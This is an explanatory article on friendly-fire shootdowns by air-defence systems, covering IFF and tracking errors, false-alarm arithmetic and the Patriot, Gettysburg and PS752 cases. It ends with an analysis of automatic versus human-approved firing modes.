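| Two tracks stay the same distance apart through every turn | Misaligned sensors reporting one object | Find out which sensor supplies each track |
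| A track jumps or turns impossibly fast | Clutter or a neighbour's echo in the gate | Compare with another radar |
| All tracks from one unit freeze or fly perfectly straight | Lost data link | Call the unit by radio |
| A known friendly aircraft appears in the wrong place | Misaligned radar or wrong clock | Ask the pilot for a position |
| Tracks keep opening and vanishing | Clutter, jamming or a misplaced gate | Check other radars and the time since restart |

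The computer can look for a drifting gate by comparing its predictions with the readings. Ordinary measurement errors average out near zero, but a drift like Patriot's pushes the readings steadily to one side of the prediction. Software could warn the crew of this pattern long before the target leaves the gate.

A restart clears accumulated clock errors but does not fix jamming or a misaligned radar. It also erases the current tracks, so the crew should choose a quiet moment and ask a neighbouring battery to cover the gap. If attacks come at random about once a day, the chance that one begins during a 90-second restart is roughly 0.1%.

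Cross-checking is safer when time allows, but a crew must know how reliably the other sensor detects missiles. Suppose a suspicious track is equally likely to be a real missile or a false track. A second radar detects 90% of real missiles in the area and has a 5% chance of showing something at the same spot by coincidence. If it also shows a track there, the chance that the missile is real rises to 95%. If it shows nothing, the chance falls to about 10%. But if damage has cut the second radar's detection rate to 50%, the chance is still 34% when it shows nothing. Crews using a damaged network should therefore be slower to dismiss a track that only their own radar has found.

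Narrowing the firing criteria, for instance by requiring two independent sensors to detect a target, reduces the risk of shooting at a false track but lets more real attackers through. It would not have helped at Dhahran, where the battery had no track to fire at. Bertuccelli asked why crews who knew about ghost targets still left Patriot in automatic mode, and pointed to the unequal harm from missing a missile and firing by mistake. If a missile could kill 1,000 people and a mistaken shot would kill 10, then under the threshold formula from the first section, the crew should fire at anything with more than about a 1% chance of being a missile. That reasoning holds only if the crew has no time to improve the picture and no other unit can take the shot.

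Handing the target to another unit works if that unit has the range, interceptors and time to engage it. The second unit should find the target with its own radar, because a position sent by the first battery may contain the same error that made the handover necessary.

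## Telling an attacker from a friend or an airliner

An accurate track shows where an object is and how it is moving, but not whose it is. Crews have to infer that from indirect evidence, most of which is better for confirming that an object is friendly than that it is hostile.

### The evidence for identity

A correct IFF reply is the strongest sign that an aircraft is friendly. Military transponders, the devices that answer IFF queries, encrypt their replies, so an enemy cannot easily fake them. Airliners answer a civilian version of the query with a four-digit code and their altitude. This reply is weaker evidence because anyone with a civilian transponder can imitate it.

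A missing reply is much weaker evidence. The pilot may have entered an expired code, or switched the transponder off over enemy territory and forgotten to turn it back on. The aircraft's wing may block the signal during a turn. The defender's equipment can also be at fault. When a Patriot battery shot down the British Tornado in 2003, either the aircraft's transponder or the battery's ability to receive its signal had failed, according to Brookings. The Defense Science Board found that Mode 4, the encrypted IFF of the time, performed "very poorly" in the Iraq war. Training exercises had shown the same weakness for years, and the board was puzzled that nobody had found the resolve and money to fix it.

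Speed distinguishes some objects well. Nothing in ordinary air traffic flies at 2 km/s, as the ballistic missile in the earlier example did. But a cruise missile at 250 to 300 m/s is about as fast as a jet returning from a mission, and a slow attack drone is about as fast as a light aircraft. Flight path can also be ambiguous. A missile aimed at an aircraft carrier and a jet about to land on it both head for the carrier, and both may be flying low.

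Crews also listen for an object's radar and radio signals. Each type of radar has its own frequencies and pulse pattern, which a computer can compare with a library of known types. A match with an enemy missile's homing radar is serious evidence. But some missiles switch that radar on only near the end of their flight, and friendly pilots often keep their radars off to avoid detection. A simple receiver gives a signal's direction but not its distance, so if a friendly jet and a missile are in the same direction, the crew may attribute the missile's signal to the jet.

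An aircraft's position and timing are also evidence of its identity, because commanders can reserve corridors, altitudes and times for friendly aircraft, and airliners follow published routes. The Defense Science Board recommended safe return corridors after the 2003 losses. A corridor protects a pilot only if the defenders know about it and their radar shows the aircraft inside it. A damaged jet may have to leave the corridor to take a shorter route, and an enemy who learns where the corridor runs can send a weapon along it.

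If there is time, the crew can call the aircraft by radio and ask the pilot to identify themselves or turn away. A pilot who complies is probably harmless, but one who stays silent may be on another frequency or not realise the call is for them. Waiting 30 seconds for an answer lets a jet or cruise missile come 7.5 to 9 km closer.

People can misidentify an aircraft even when they can see it. In 1994, American F-15 pilots over northern Iraq mistook two US Army Black Hawk helicopters for Hinds, a Soviet-designed type, and shot them down, killing all 26 people on board. The two types differ in many visible ways (NDU Press, 2023).

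A former US Air Force fighter pilot described the usual order of checks in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s*. A defending fighter pilot first sends an IFF query and, if no friendly reply comes back, moves in for a visual identification. In the former pilot's view, even an aircraft with its transponder off is not a legitimate target unless it shows hostile intent. A ship's crew facing a possible cruise missile at night cannot make all these checks, so they depend more on IFF, the track and reports from other units.

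### Why most alarms can be false

The Defense Science Board reported nine ballistic missile attacks and 41,000 allied sorties in 30 days of the 2003 Iraq war. When friendly sorties outnumber attacks by this much, false alarms can outnumber real ones. A short formula gives the accuracy a classifier would need to prevent this.

Suppose a classifier judges each missile and each flight once. Let *A* be the number of attackers, *F* the number of friendly flights, *s* the share of attackers it catches, and *f* the share of friendly flights it mislabels as attackers. The share of its alarms that are right is

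*sA* / (*sA* + *fF*)

If the classifier catches 99% of missiles and mislabels 0.1% of aircraft, the rate that gave 41 false alarms in the first section, an alarm is right about 18% of the time. Catching every missile would barely change this, because the false alarms would remain. Reducing *f* helps far more:

| Friendly flights mislabelled | False alarms | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|
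| 1 in 100 | 410 | 2% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 41 | 18% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 4.1 | 68% |
| 1 in 87,000 | 0.47 | 95% |

By the threshold formula, 18% is enough to justify firing if a missed attack is more than about 4.6 times as bad as a wrong shot. Commanders in 2003 worried about chemical warheads, so some might well have judged a missed attack to be that much worse, but they would also have had to accept shooting at 41 of their own aircraft in a month.

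Among other simplifications, the calculation treats each sortie as one classification, but about 60 Patriot units were watching the sky, and many could see the same aircraft repeatedly. The Defense Science Board put the possible sightings of friendly aircraft in the millions. If there were two million, and each had an independent 1 in 87,000 chance of causing a false alarm, the expected number of false alarms would be about 23 instead of about half of one. Keeping it at half would require an error rate of about 1 in 4 million per sighting.

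Sightings are not really independent, though. An aircraft with a broken transponder fails the IFF check every time, while one with a working transponder may pass every time, so errors cluster on a few aircraft and fewer aircraft are at risk than the number of sightings suggests. Most flights also look nothing like a ballistic missile. The dangerous cases are flights that briefly resemble one, such as a jet descending steeply towards a battery. An average over 41,000 sorties does not show how high the error rate may be for these flights.

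The actual record shows that a low average error rate can offer little reassurance. Patriot crews fired at all nine missiles and at two friendly aircraft, and three people died. The error rate was one wrong target per 20,500 sorties, excluding any false alarms that crews rejected.

The ratio of missiles to aircraft also changes from hour to hour. If satellites have just detected a launch and only ten friendly aircraft are nearby, the same classifier will produce on average 0.99 correct alarms and 0.01 false ones, so an alarm is about 99% likely to be right. Early warning can therefore improve identification more than a much better classifier would, and a false belief about what is in the air can harm it just as much.

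A second check can remove many false alarms if its errors are independent of the first. Suppose the crew fires only when the classifier raises an alarm and the aircraft gives no IFF reply. Missiles never reply. With the 18% classifier, the value of this check depends on how often friendly aircraft also fail to reply:

| Friendly aircraft giving no reply | False alarms left | Share of alarms that are right |
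|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2 | 81% |
| 50% | 20.5 | 30% |
| 100% | 41 | 18% |

In the last row, the defender's IFF set is broken, so the lack of a reply doesn't help distinguish an attacker from a friend. A crew that doesn't know the set is broken will treat an alarm with an 18% chance of being correct as if it had an 81% chance.

### USS Gettysburg, December 2024

In the early hours of 22 December 2024, the Aegis cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down an American F/A-18 Super Hornet over the Red Sea and narrowly missed a second. Both crew members of the downed jet ejected and survived. The Navy published its investigation, heavily redacted, a year later, and Air Force Times gives the most detailed account of its timeline.

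Gettysburg ran air defence for the carrier USS Harry S. Truman and its escorts, but had operated with them on only seven of the 45 days before the shootdown, according to TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*. Link 16, the data link between the ships and jets, had been dropping out for weeks. The cruiser's IFF set intermittently showed old replies, failed to show replies in Mode 5 (the successor to Mode 4), or failed to match them to tracks from the network that shares radar data.

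On 21 December Truman launched strikes on Houthi targets in Yemen. Gettysburg's crew did not help plan them, and the air defence plan did not reach every unit. Link 16 then failed from about 6 p.m. to just after 9 p.m. The Houthis responded sooner than the crew expected, and the group spent several hours fighting off drones and anti-ship cruise missiles, as Fabey reports in *Investigations highlight mishaps of USS Harry S Truman deployment*. Commanders reassigned some of the strike jets to defend the ships, which surprised Gettysburg's captain so much that he called his superiors about it.

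A new watch took over in the cruiser's combat information centre while the jets were coming back to land. Nobody had told them about the IFF fault, according to The Washington Times (2025). The cruiser had also reduced its radar coverage until shortly before the shooting so that its helicopter could land, and the radar aircraft overhead was having trouble with its radar. Crew members thought all the friendly aircraft had landed. The cruiser's displays labelled two Super Hornets still in the air "unknown", and the crew mistook them for cruise missiles.

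At about 11:25 p.m. Greenwich time, Gettysburg fired a Standard Missile at the first jet as it approached the carrier. The jet's crew saw the launch and assumed the target was a drone. When the missile turned towards them, they ejected. At 11:25 the strike group's lawyer saw blue tracks, which mark friendly forces, on what the group had taken for a cruise missile, and then someone said "Stop shooting at us" over the radio.

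About a minute after firing at the first jet, Gettysburg fired at the second. The pilot lit the afterburners, and the missile passed one or two aircraft lengths behind the jet before falling into the sea. The cruiser's crew also targeted a third jet but did not fire. Word of a possible mistake was spreading, but for almost five minutes after the first report of an engagement, the strike group's watch officer gave no order to cease fire or break off.

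The crew's belief that every friendly jet had landed was a major cause of the mistake. In the formula above, that belief amounts to setting *F* to zero, which would make every alarm correct no matter how poor the classifier is. Hours of real missile attacks made the mistake more likely, and the missing IFF replies seemed to confirm the belief. Investigators blamed an "expectation and false belief" that IFF and Link 16 were working.

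Investigators placed most of the responsibility on the captain, whose decision to fire was "neither reasonable nor prudent", according to Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps* (2025). They also criticised the crew for relying too heavily on the ship's technology. Task & Purpose's *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night* reports that they also found that sailors across the strike group had enough information and time to prevent the shootdown. Investigators added that the admiral in charge should have stopped the second shot.

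The captain made the decision, but his equipment had problems that also affected other ships. A Navy officer told TWZ and other reporters that the IFF fault affected ships "across the board". The Navy has since spent more than $55 million correcting Aegis deficiencies. Vice Admiral George Wikoff, the fleet commander, wrote that he himself had failed to assess how much risk had built up in the group.

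### Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752

On 8 January 2020 an Iranian Revolutionary Guards missile unit shot down a Ukrainian Boeing 737 shortly after it took off from Tehran, killing 176 people, including 55 Canadians (Fox and Van Themsche, 2021, *Release of Iran's final safety investigation report into the downing of PS752*). Iran had fired missiles at American forces in Iraq a few hours earlier and expected retaliation, but it had kept its airspace open to airliners.

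Iran's civil aviation authority published a factual report that July. The unit had a Tor-M1, a short-range missile system on a tracked vehicle. According to Janes, the crew failed to realign the system with north after moving it, which left its bearings wrong by 107°. The airliner was coming from the airport, southeast of the unit, but the system showed it to the northeast, at a bearing of 52°.

An error that large moves everything on the display. An aircraft 20 km away appears about 32 km from its true position, and its displayed course is off by 107°. An airliner climbing along its assigned route therefore appears off that route, heading in a direction no airliner should take. Its distance and closing speed remain correct, so they don't reveal the fault.

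The airliner had gone through the checks that should have protected it. AIN's *Iran Says Air Defense System Failings Caused PS752 Shootdown* (2020) reports that Iran's military had given civilian controllers instructions about departures just over two hours before the shootdown. By Iran's account, controllers passed the Ukrainian flight's request to the military's air defence coordination centre, which cleared it. The centre knew about the flight, but the missile crew did not connect it with the object on their display. The crew tried to report the object to the centre within 30 seconds of detecting it. The operator then fired without authorisation, according to WGBH's *Iranian report details chain of mistakes in shooting down Ukrainian passenger plane* (2020).

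Iran's final report of March 2021 again attributed the shootdown to a unit that mistook the airliner for a "hostile target", according to Iran International's *Ukrainian Flight Shot Down As Misidentified Target, Iran Final Report Claims*. The first missile's explosion damaged the aircraft's systems, and the second missile probably had no effect.

Canada published its own analysis, *The Downing of Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752* (2021), three months later. Canada agreed with Iran that the operator probably mistook the airliner for a hostile target, and its investigators found no evidence of premeditation. The two countries disagreed about why one operator's mistake was enough to bring the aircraft down. Canada did not find it credible that the operator was the sole cause, because command and control, procedures and training exist to prevent such a mistake. Iran had provided no substantive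 information about any of them. Prime Minister Trudeau and two of his ministers, Garneau and Alghabra, held Iran's civilian and military authorities "fully responsible".

Neither account comes from a neutral party with full access. Iran was investigating its own forces. Canada relied partly on intelligence, and Iran had kept Canadian and Ukrainian investigators from fully examining the site, according to CJME. But Canada's objection holds even if Iran's sequence of events is entirely accurate. A missile unit near a busy airport was ready to fire with its bearings off by more than 90 degrees, and one person could launch without permission. Better procedures could have caught either problem.

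### Kuwait and Hormuz, 2026

Three American F-15E fighters went down over Kuwait on 2 March 2026, the third day of the Iran war, and all six crew members survived. US Central Command said the same day that "Kuwaiti air defenses" had shot them down by mistake during an attack by Iranian aircraft, missiles and drones (*Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe*, 2026). Kuwait acknowledged the incident, and Central Command opened an investigation. In September the Congressional Research Service also listed the three jets as lost to friendly fire, as Valduga (2026) reports in *Três F-15E dos EUA foram destruídos por fogo amigo*.

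Press reports point to a fighter, although "air defenses" suggests missiles fired from the ground. People familiar with the incident told Air & Space Forces Magazine the next day that they suspected at least one Kuwaiti F/A-18. The former pilot quoted earlier thought that the crews' survival fitted a small heat-seeking missile fired from behind, but he had no evidence about the shot itself. It was unclear whether the F-15Es had their IFF transponders on. Kuwaiti forces had reason to be nervous, because an Iranian drone had killed six American soldiers in the country the day before.

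The second loss came on 4 December 2026, when an American F-16 went down near the Strait of Hormuz. Before the crash, Iran had launched drones and missiles at ships and American forces in the area. Two days after the crash, Central Command gave a preliminary assessment that the pilot had ejected "due to incorrect targeting by another U.S. aircraft" (quoted in Slayton, 2026, *F-16 that crashed in Strait of Hormuz went down after 'incorrect targeting'*). The pilot was in good condition after a rescue that several outlets said involved an uncrewed boat. An unnamed US official also confirmed that American forces had fired on the jet, according to Toropin (2026), in *U.S. military explains cause of F16 crash over the Middle East*. It is unclear whether a missile hit it. On the day of the assessment, the Pentagon's chief spokesman announced that the department would replace the term "friendly fire"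 with "incorrect targeting".

New Lines Magazine's *A Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait Points to the Peril of AI* presents the Kuwait losses as a warning about AI. No public finding attributes either incident to automation. If a Kuwaiti pilot did fire, the case may be more like the Black Hawk shootdown of 1994 than the Patriot shootdowns of 2003. Both losses still resemble the Gettysburg incident in that each happened during or soon after real attacks, when the defenders had good reason to expect another.

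### Checks that would have helped

Gettysburg's crew could have tested their IFF set on aircraft they had already identified as friendly by other means. A single missing reply from a known friend proves little, particularly when a fault comes and goes. Suppose a working set misses 5% of replies and a faulty one misses half. If the crew sends ten queries to known friends and treats three or more misses as a fault, they will catch a faulty set about 95% of the time and wrongly suspect a good one about 1% of the time. (This assumes that each miss is independent, so the queries should go to different aircraft or be spread over time.) The crew then has to tell the next watch the result. Some of Gettysburg's crew knew about the faults, but those on duty during the shooting did not.

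A count of aircraft would have tested the belief that everyone had landed. The carrier's crew knew how many jets had launched and how many were back on deck. If the numbers differed, some were still flying, whatever the cruiser's displays showed. This check does not depend on IFF, Link 16 or radar, so the faults that had spoiled the other evidence could not have affected it. Asking would have taken only a few seconds, and the chance that this wait would reveal an innocent aircraft (*r* in the waiting rule from the section on time) would have been high.

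After moving the system, the Tor-M1 crew could have checked its alignment by comparing a known airliner's bearing on their display with its bearing from another radar or from air traffic control. A single comparison would have made the 107° error obvious. Until the crew corrected the alignment, a corridor or a flight schedule would not have helped, because the display would have shown every airliner in the wrong place. The next safeguard was the call to the coordination centre, which had the information to rule out the aircraft as a threat. This safeguard works only if the crew holds fire when the call fails, at least against an object that might be an airliner. Holding fire would lead to deaths if the object were a missile, which is a strong reason to close the airspace when the military expects an attack.

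Too little is public about the two 2026 incidents to say which check failed. If press accounts of Kuwait are right, a fighter fired the shots in daylight, at around 7 a.m., and its pilot may have been close enough to identify the aircraft by eye. An F-15E has a distinctive shape, but an F/A-18 also has two tail fins, and the 1994 pilots misidentified their targets even after looking at them. A call to the controllers directing American aircraft would have been a more independent check.

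After a crew has fired, a quick order to stop can still save the next aircraft and sometimes the one already fired on. The Standard Missile that Gettysburg used needs the ship's radar to light up the target in the last seconds, so breaking off the engagement can make it miss. For the order to come in time, people outside the firing crew must speak up as soon as they doubt that the target is hostile. The pilots under attack spoke up within about a minute.

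## Choosing how much the system may do on its own

Gettysburg's captain personally decided to fire. A commander can also leave that decision to the computer, either for every track or only for certain kinds of track. Commanders usually have to make this choice before an attack, when they can only guess what it will look like.

### The modes side by side

Kahn and colleagues match the settings of the two systems, which run from the most human work to the least:

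| What the computer does | Patriot | Aegis | What the crew does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tracks objects | Manual identification | Manual identification | Identifies each track, chooses targets and fires |
| Also assigns identities | Automatic identification mode | IFF, identification and drop-track doctrine | Checks identities, chooses targets and fires |
| Also picks out threats | Semi-automatic mode | Auto-SM doctrine | Orders each engagement |
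| Also fires | Automatic mode | Auto-Special doctrine | Can halt an engagement |

Despite its name, Auto-SM (SM stands for Standard Missile) requires the crew to order the launch after the computer alerts them to a threatening track. Under Auto-Special, the computer launches unless someone stops it.

On Aegis, the crew can activate each kind of doctrine statement separately and limit it to certain tracks. Suppose a ship is off a hostile coast, and its captain activates an Auto-Special statement with four conditions (invented for this example):

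- Area: within 40 km of the ship, on the side facing the coast
- Speed: above 250 m/s
- Course: within 5° of the ship
- Identity: hostile

The area condition excludes an airline route on the seaward side. The speed condition excludes helicopters and slow drones, which the crew has time to deal with. The course condition excludes aircraft that are only passing. But a friendly jet flying back from the coast to a carrier just behind the ship could meet all three conditions, so its safety would depend on the identity condition.

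How much that condition protects the jet depends on who assigns the identity. If a sailor has to label a track as hostile, a person has judged it, even though the computer fires. But the captain may have activated an identification statement that labels any fast track from the coast as hostile if it gives no IFF reply. The system could then detect a jet with a broken transponder and fire at it without anyone judging the track. Each statement might look cautious by itself, so the captain has to check what they do together.

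Replacing Auto-Special with Auto-SM keeps the same conditions but makes the ship wait for a human order. In the earlier example of a 900 m/s missile, waiting 10 seconds for the captain moved the intercept from 7 or 8 km away to about 3 km away.

Patriot's automatic mode gives commanders less room to adjust. In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017), an Army Research Laboratory psychologist who had worked on Patriot for more than 35 years, calls it "mostly an all-or-none operating mode" with few points at which operators can influence an engagement. One of the contractor's engineers told him that the firing logic came from Safeguard, an American system of the 1970s for stopping nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Safeguard's designers could accept a high risk of mistakes because it would fire only in a nuclear war, whereas Patriot operates at lower altitudes, among friendly aircraft.

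Hawley's early studies suggested that automatic mode was unsuitable against aircraft, and when the Army fielded Patriot in 1984, it instructed crews not to use automatic mode. In the 1991 Gulf War, ballistic missile engagements were too fast and complex for semi-automatic mode, so crews switched to automatic. Despite anecdotal reports of near misses with friendly aircraft, the Army left the war confident in the system. Hawley urged caution in a 1992 paper and in conversations with the people developing Patriot and its training, but he says his warnings had no effect.

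### The RAF Tornado, 23 March 2003

At 2:48 a.m. local time on 23 March 2003 (22 March GMT, the date many accounts use), two RAF Tornados were returning from Iraq to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait. The second had just begun its descent when a Patriot crew watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles saw it on their display. According to the Ministry of Defence, the symbol indicated an anti-radiation missile coming directly at them. The system sent an IFF query and got no reply, and the crew launched. The interceptor hit the Tornado at about 5,500 m and killed both men on board, Flight Lieutenants Kevin Main and David Williams.

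Accounts differ on the battery's mode. Scharre (2016), in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, writes that a human had to approve each engagement and that the operator authorised this one. Breaking Defense reports that Patriot batteries were in automatic mode at the time. The British inquiry fits Scharre's account better, since it describes a crew that had about a minute to decide and then launched. Both accounts could be partly right, because Hawley mentions batteries in "tactical ballistic missile automatic mode", which suggests that a crew could leave ballistic missiles to the computer and still decide on other targets themselves. The inquiry also lists "autonomous" operation as a contributing factor, but there the term means that the battery had no direct links to its headquarters.

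Human approval failed to prevent the shootdown because the crew had very little evidence for refusing. The computer identified missiles by their flight profile and other features, including the lack of an IFF reply, so the Tornado's missing reply gave the crew no evidence beyond what the computer had already used. A human check adds most when the person has evidence the computer lacks, and this crew had no data link to supply it. They also believed they were the target, and the Army had trained them to trust the system.

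The British inquiry found several other missing protections:

- **Narrow classification rules.** The computer's criteria covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world. The inquiry thought they should have matched the weapons Iraq was known to have.
- **A second IFF code.** The battery's equipment for Mode 4, the encrypted IFF, was working, but nobody had loaded the codes for Mode 1, an unencrypted version that all coalition aircraft used.
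- **A warning in the cockpit.** The inquiry concluded that the Tornado's IFF had a fault, most likely a power failure, and that some power failures gave the crew no warning.
- **Safe routes.** The Tornado followed the published speeds and heights for its return, but the procedures did not take account of where the Patriot batteries were.
- **Stricter rules of engagement.** The self-defence rules let the crew fire at a supposed anti-radiation missile without an outside check.

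The Mode 1 codes might not have saved the Tornado. Without them, the battery depended on Mode 4 alone, as McCarthy (2013) points out in *A System Theoretic Safety Analysis of Friendly Fire Prevention*. But if a power failure had shut down the aircraft's whole IFF set, the Tornado could not have replied in either mode.

Ground crew tested the Tornado's Mode 4 IFF before the aircraft started its engines and found it working, but the inquiry found no firm evidence that the aircraft answered any query during the mission. An IFF test in the air would have been more useful. The head of RAF Strike Command later recommended that every aircraft exchange a test query and reply with a controller after take-off.

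The American investigation found no negligence. It concluded that the crew had fired in "perceived self-defense" and within the rules, according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). Caplin (2004), a British defence minister, told Parliament that no single cause was to blame. If both are right, punishing the crew would not have fixed the problem, because another crew following the same rules could also have fired.

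### The US Navy F/A-18, 2 April 2003

After the Tornado's loss, commanders left batteries in automatic mode but put their launchers on standby. A battery could still track and select targets, but it could not fire until someone returned a launcher to ready. Hawley thinks commanders wanted a second look before each launch.

On 2 April, Lieutenant Nathan White was flying an F/A-18 over central Iraq, back to the carrier USS Kitty Hawk. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) summarises US Central Command's account of what happened next. A Patriot battery reported an incoming Iraqi missile to its command centre, which labelled the track a missile. Seconds later, a battery closer to the front also reported a missile, and judged that it and the troops it was defending were the target. The matching reports made operators at all three sites more confident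 that the track was a missile.

The tactical director, in charge at the command centre, ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." According to Hawley, the director only wanted to prepare to fire. But the batteries were still in automatic mode, so the first launcher to become ready would fire. The director either did not know this or forgot it under pressure. Two interceptors launched. White's father says in NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown* that White radioed that he had seen them and tried to evade, but they destroyed his aircraft in less than 10 seconds.

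It is unclear what the computer had detected. Central Command found that the batteries had mistaken White's aircraft for a missile. Hawley instead describes a false track caused by radar interference. In his account, the interceptors used their own radars to search for a missile that did not exist and found White's jet. Theodore Postol, an MIT professor quoted in MIT Technology Review's *Preventing "Fratricide"* (2005), suggests that batteries placed close together may have picked up one another's radar signals. He also thinks something was wrong with the interceptors' homing, because they should have searched only a limited area.

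The remedy depends on which account is correct. Better rules for telling aircraft from missiles would address the problem Central Command described, but would do little about a track that matches no real object. If Postol is right about the interference, the two batteries' reports may also have had a common cause, in which case their agreement was much weaker evidence than the operators thought.

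The standby rule failed because it combined two decisions in one switch. A commander returned a launcher to ready to prepare for a possible attack, but if a target was waiting, this also fired the missile. The director could have avoided this by first ordering the batteries into semi-automatic mode, so that firing needed a separate order. A display at the command centre showing each battery's mode, or software that required confirmation whenever a launcher became ready with a target waiting, might also have prevented the launch.

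Central Command's summary, quoted by NBC News, adds that "proper procedures for obtaining launch status were violated", but does not explain how. An Army board recommended a reprimand for the tactical director for not halting the engagement after launch. Patriot crews can abort an interceptor in flight, but this crew had only seconds to realise that the target was not a missile. Hawley considers the reprimand unfair and based on hindsight. Central Command announced that it would punish no one.

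The Air Force, which had operational control of Patriot units, then barred them from firing without its specific authorisation, even in self-defence. This made another mistaken shot less likely, but there is often too little time to get permission before intercepting a ballistic missile. Hawley writes that the decision effectively took Patriot "out of the fight". No more ballistic missiles came, so nobody found out how much the restriction would have weakened the defence. Similar limits were still in place when he wrote in 2017.

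The Army also had earlier warnings. Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, writes that a series of tests had shown that Patriot could misclassify tracks. Developers did not fully fix the problem, and crews did not learn of it through their training or procedures.

### The Army and the Navy

Kahn and colleagues argue that the Army and the Navy made opposite choices with similar technology. In their account, the Army is biased towards the system, with an automatic default and training to trust the computer, while the Navy is biased towards the human, with several people helping to identify a track. Their Navy example is USS Vincennes, where Aegis correctly showed the Iranian airliner climbing while the crew reported that it was descending.

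The Patriot half of the comparison is well supported. The Defense Science Board also found that Patriot's operating protocol was "largely automatic" and that operators learned to trust the software. The Tornado case shows that this trust mattered even when a person had to approve the shot.

But the two services had different jobs. In the 2003 war, Patriot was assigned to stop ballistic missiles and could fire at anti-radiation missiles only in self-defence. An Aegis ship has to defend itself and others against a mix of aircraft, drones and missiles, often with friendly jets landing nearby. A service that mainly expects ballistic missiles has a good reason to prefer automatic mode, whatever its culture. Comparing accidents also leaves out the benefits of the Army's choice. The Defense Science Board judged that eight of Patriot's nine engagements of ballistic missiles succeeded and that the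 ninth probably did.

The equipment also differs more than Kahn and colleagues suggest. An Aegis captain can limit automatic fire to one area and one kind of track. Hawley describes Patriot's automatic mode as all-or-none, so a commander who wants automatic fire against ballistic missiles has fewer ways to restrict it. The Army's apparent trust in machines may partly be a result of Patriot's more limited controls.

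The Army's approach has also changed over time. It advised against automatic mode in 1984, used it in 1991, made it the default by 2002 and lost much of its freedom to fire in 2003. The comparison relies partly on old documents, including a Navy training manual from 1991 and Army manuals from 1987 to 2002, so it provides little evidence of how either service works today.

The Vincennes incident is weak evidence that the Navy distrusted its computers. A crew can misread a correct display because they are frightened or expect an attack, without having a view on whether to trust it. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge in a note that research on the incident points to the display's design and to other mental biases.

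Gettysburg shot down the Super Hornet a month after their paper came out, and that case fits their description of the Navy even less well. According to Marine Corps Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025), investigators found that the captain had "low situational awareness" and criticised the crew for relying too much on the ship's technology. If the Navy's training had made its crews sceptical of their equipment, those on duty that night should have been quicker to question the missing IFF replies. The article also describes a long pattern of rushed training and failed equipment, which could make a good policy fail.

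The comparison shows that a service's defaults and training can matter as much as the label on a mode. Judging which service chose better would also require knowing how many friendly aircraft each system tracked, how many real attacks it faced and how many it stopped. For Aegis, most of those figures are not public.

### Approval or veto

A simple model shows how much difference the choice of mode makes. Suppose the computer recommends firing at a track. Let *q* be the chance that the responsible person does not respond in time because they are overloaded, distracted or asleep. Let *e* be the chance that a person who does respond accepts a wrong recommendation. The chance that a wrong recommendation leads to a shot is

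(1 − *q*) × *e* if a person must approve

*q* + (1 − *q*) × *e* if a person can only veto

The two differ by exactly *q*. With *q* at 20%, the chance of a wrong shot is:

| Crew | Approval required | Veto only |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts 90% of wrong recommendations | 72% | 92% |
| Accepts 10% of wrong recommendations | 8% | 28% |

In this example, requiring approval prevents 20 wrong shots per 100 wrong recommendations, while a crew that questions recommendations more prevents 64. But when the recommendation is right, requiring approval means the battery fails to fire at 20 of every 100 real attackers because nobody responds.

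The better mode therefore depends on how often the computer is right when it recommends firing. Call this share *P*. As before, *M* is the harm from a missed attack and *W* is the harm from a wrong shot. Switching from approval to veto adds *q* × (1 − *P*) × *W* of expected harm from wrong shots and removes *q* × *P* × *M* of expected harm from missed attacks. The *q* cancels, so automatic mode does less harm when *P* is greater than *W* / (*W* + *M*), the same threshold as for firing at a single track.

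If a commander considers the two harms equally bad, the threshold is 50%. In the earlier example based on the Iraq war, 18% of alarms were right, so a person should have to approve each shot. Just after a detected launch, with few friendly aircraft nearby, 99% were right, which favours automatic mode.

The model leaves out the time that approval takes. Including it would strengthen the case for automatic mode against fast missiles. The model also assumes that people are equally attentive in both modes, but someone who rarely has to act may pay less attention, which counts against automatic mode.

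**The case for automatic mode** is strongest in a saturation attack. Hawley criticises how the Army used Patriot, but accepts that human operators could not cope with a large number of ballistic missiles if they had to control each engagement. In the earlier example of 300 m/s missiles, a captain who approved each shot separately had time for only six. Approving the whole group with one order would be quicker, but close to automatic mode.

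Crew fatigue raises *q*, which makes the choice of mode more important without favouring either side. Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the Army's air defence centre after the 2003 shootdowns, described the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Supporters can also point out that a battery that needs approval will hold fire if a tired operator freezes, but that operator would also be too tired to veto a bad shot. If most alarms are false, a tired crew is a reason to require approval and relieve the crew sooner.

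**The first argument against automatic mode** is what Hawley calls brittleness, the computer's inability to handle unusual or ambiguous situations reliably. Narrower rules, which the British inquiry recommended for anti-radiation missiles, can reduce this problem. But rules that fit only an enemy's known weapons will miss an unknown one. A safer compromise is to use the narrow rules for automatic fire and keep the broad ones for alerting the crew, so that they are still warned of an unfamiliar weapon.

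Scharre worries more about the scale of a failure. A faulty automatic system can keep firing at wrong targets until it runs out of ammunition, and every battery with the same software may make the same mistake. People vary more, so thousands of them are unlikely to make the same error at once. The risk of repeated errors is a good reason to limit how many interceptors a battery may fire before someone reviews the results. But variation among people offers less protection when they share information. Operators at three sites agreed on the false missile in 2003, and Gettysburg's crew fired at two friendly jets and targeted a third.

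Another objection is that human oversight can be nominal. American air defence systems have long had to operate under "positive human control", but Hawley says that nobody clearly defined it. In practice, it could mean little more than "a warm body" at the controls. He adds that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in effect fully automated. The Tornado case shows that this applies whether the crew must approve the system's actions or can only veto them, so adding an approval button is not enough. The Defense Science Board recommended giving operators more control, which it said would require new software, displays and training.

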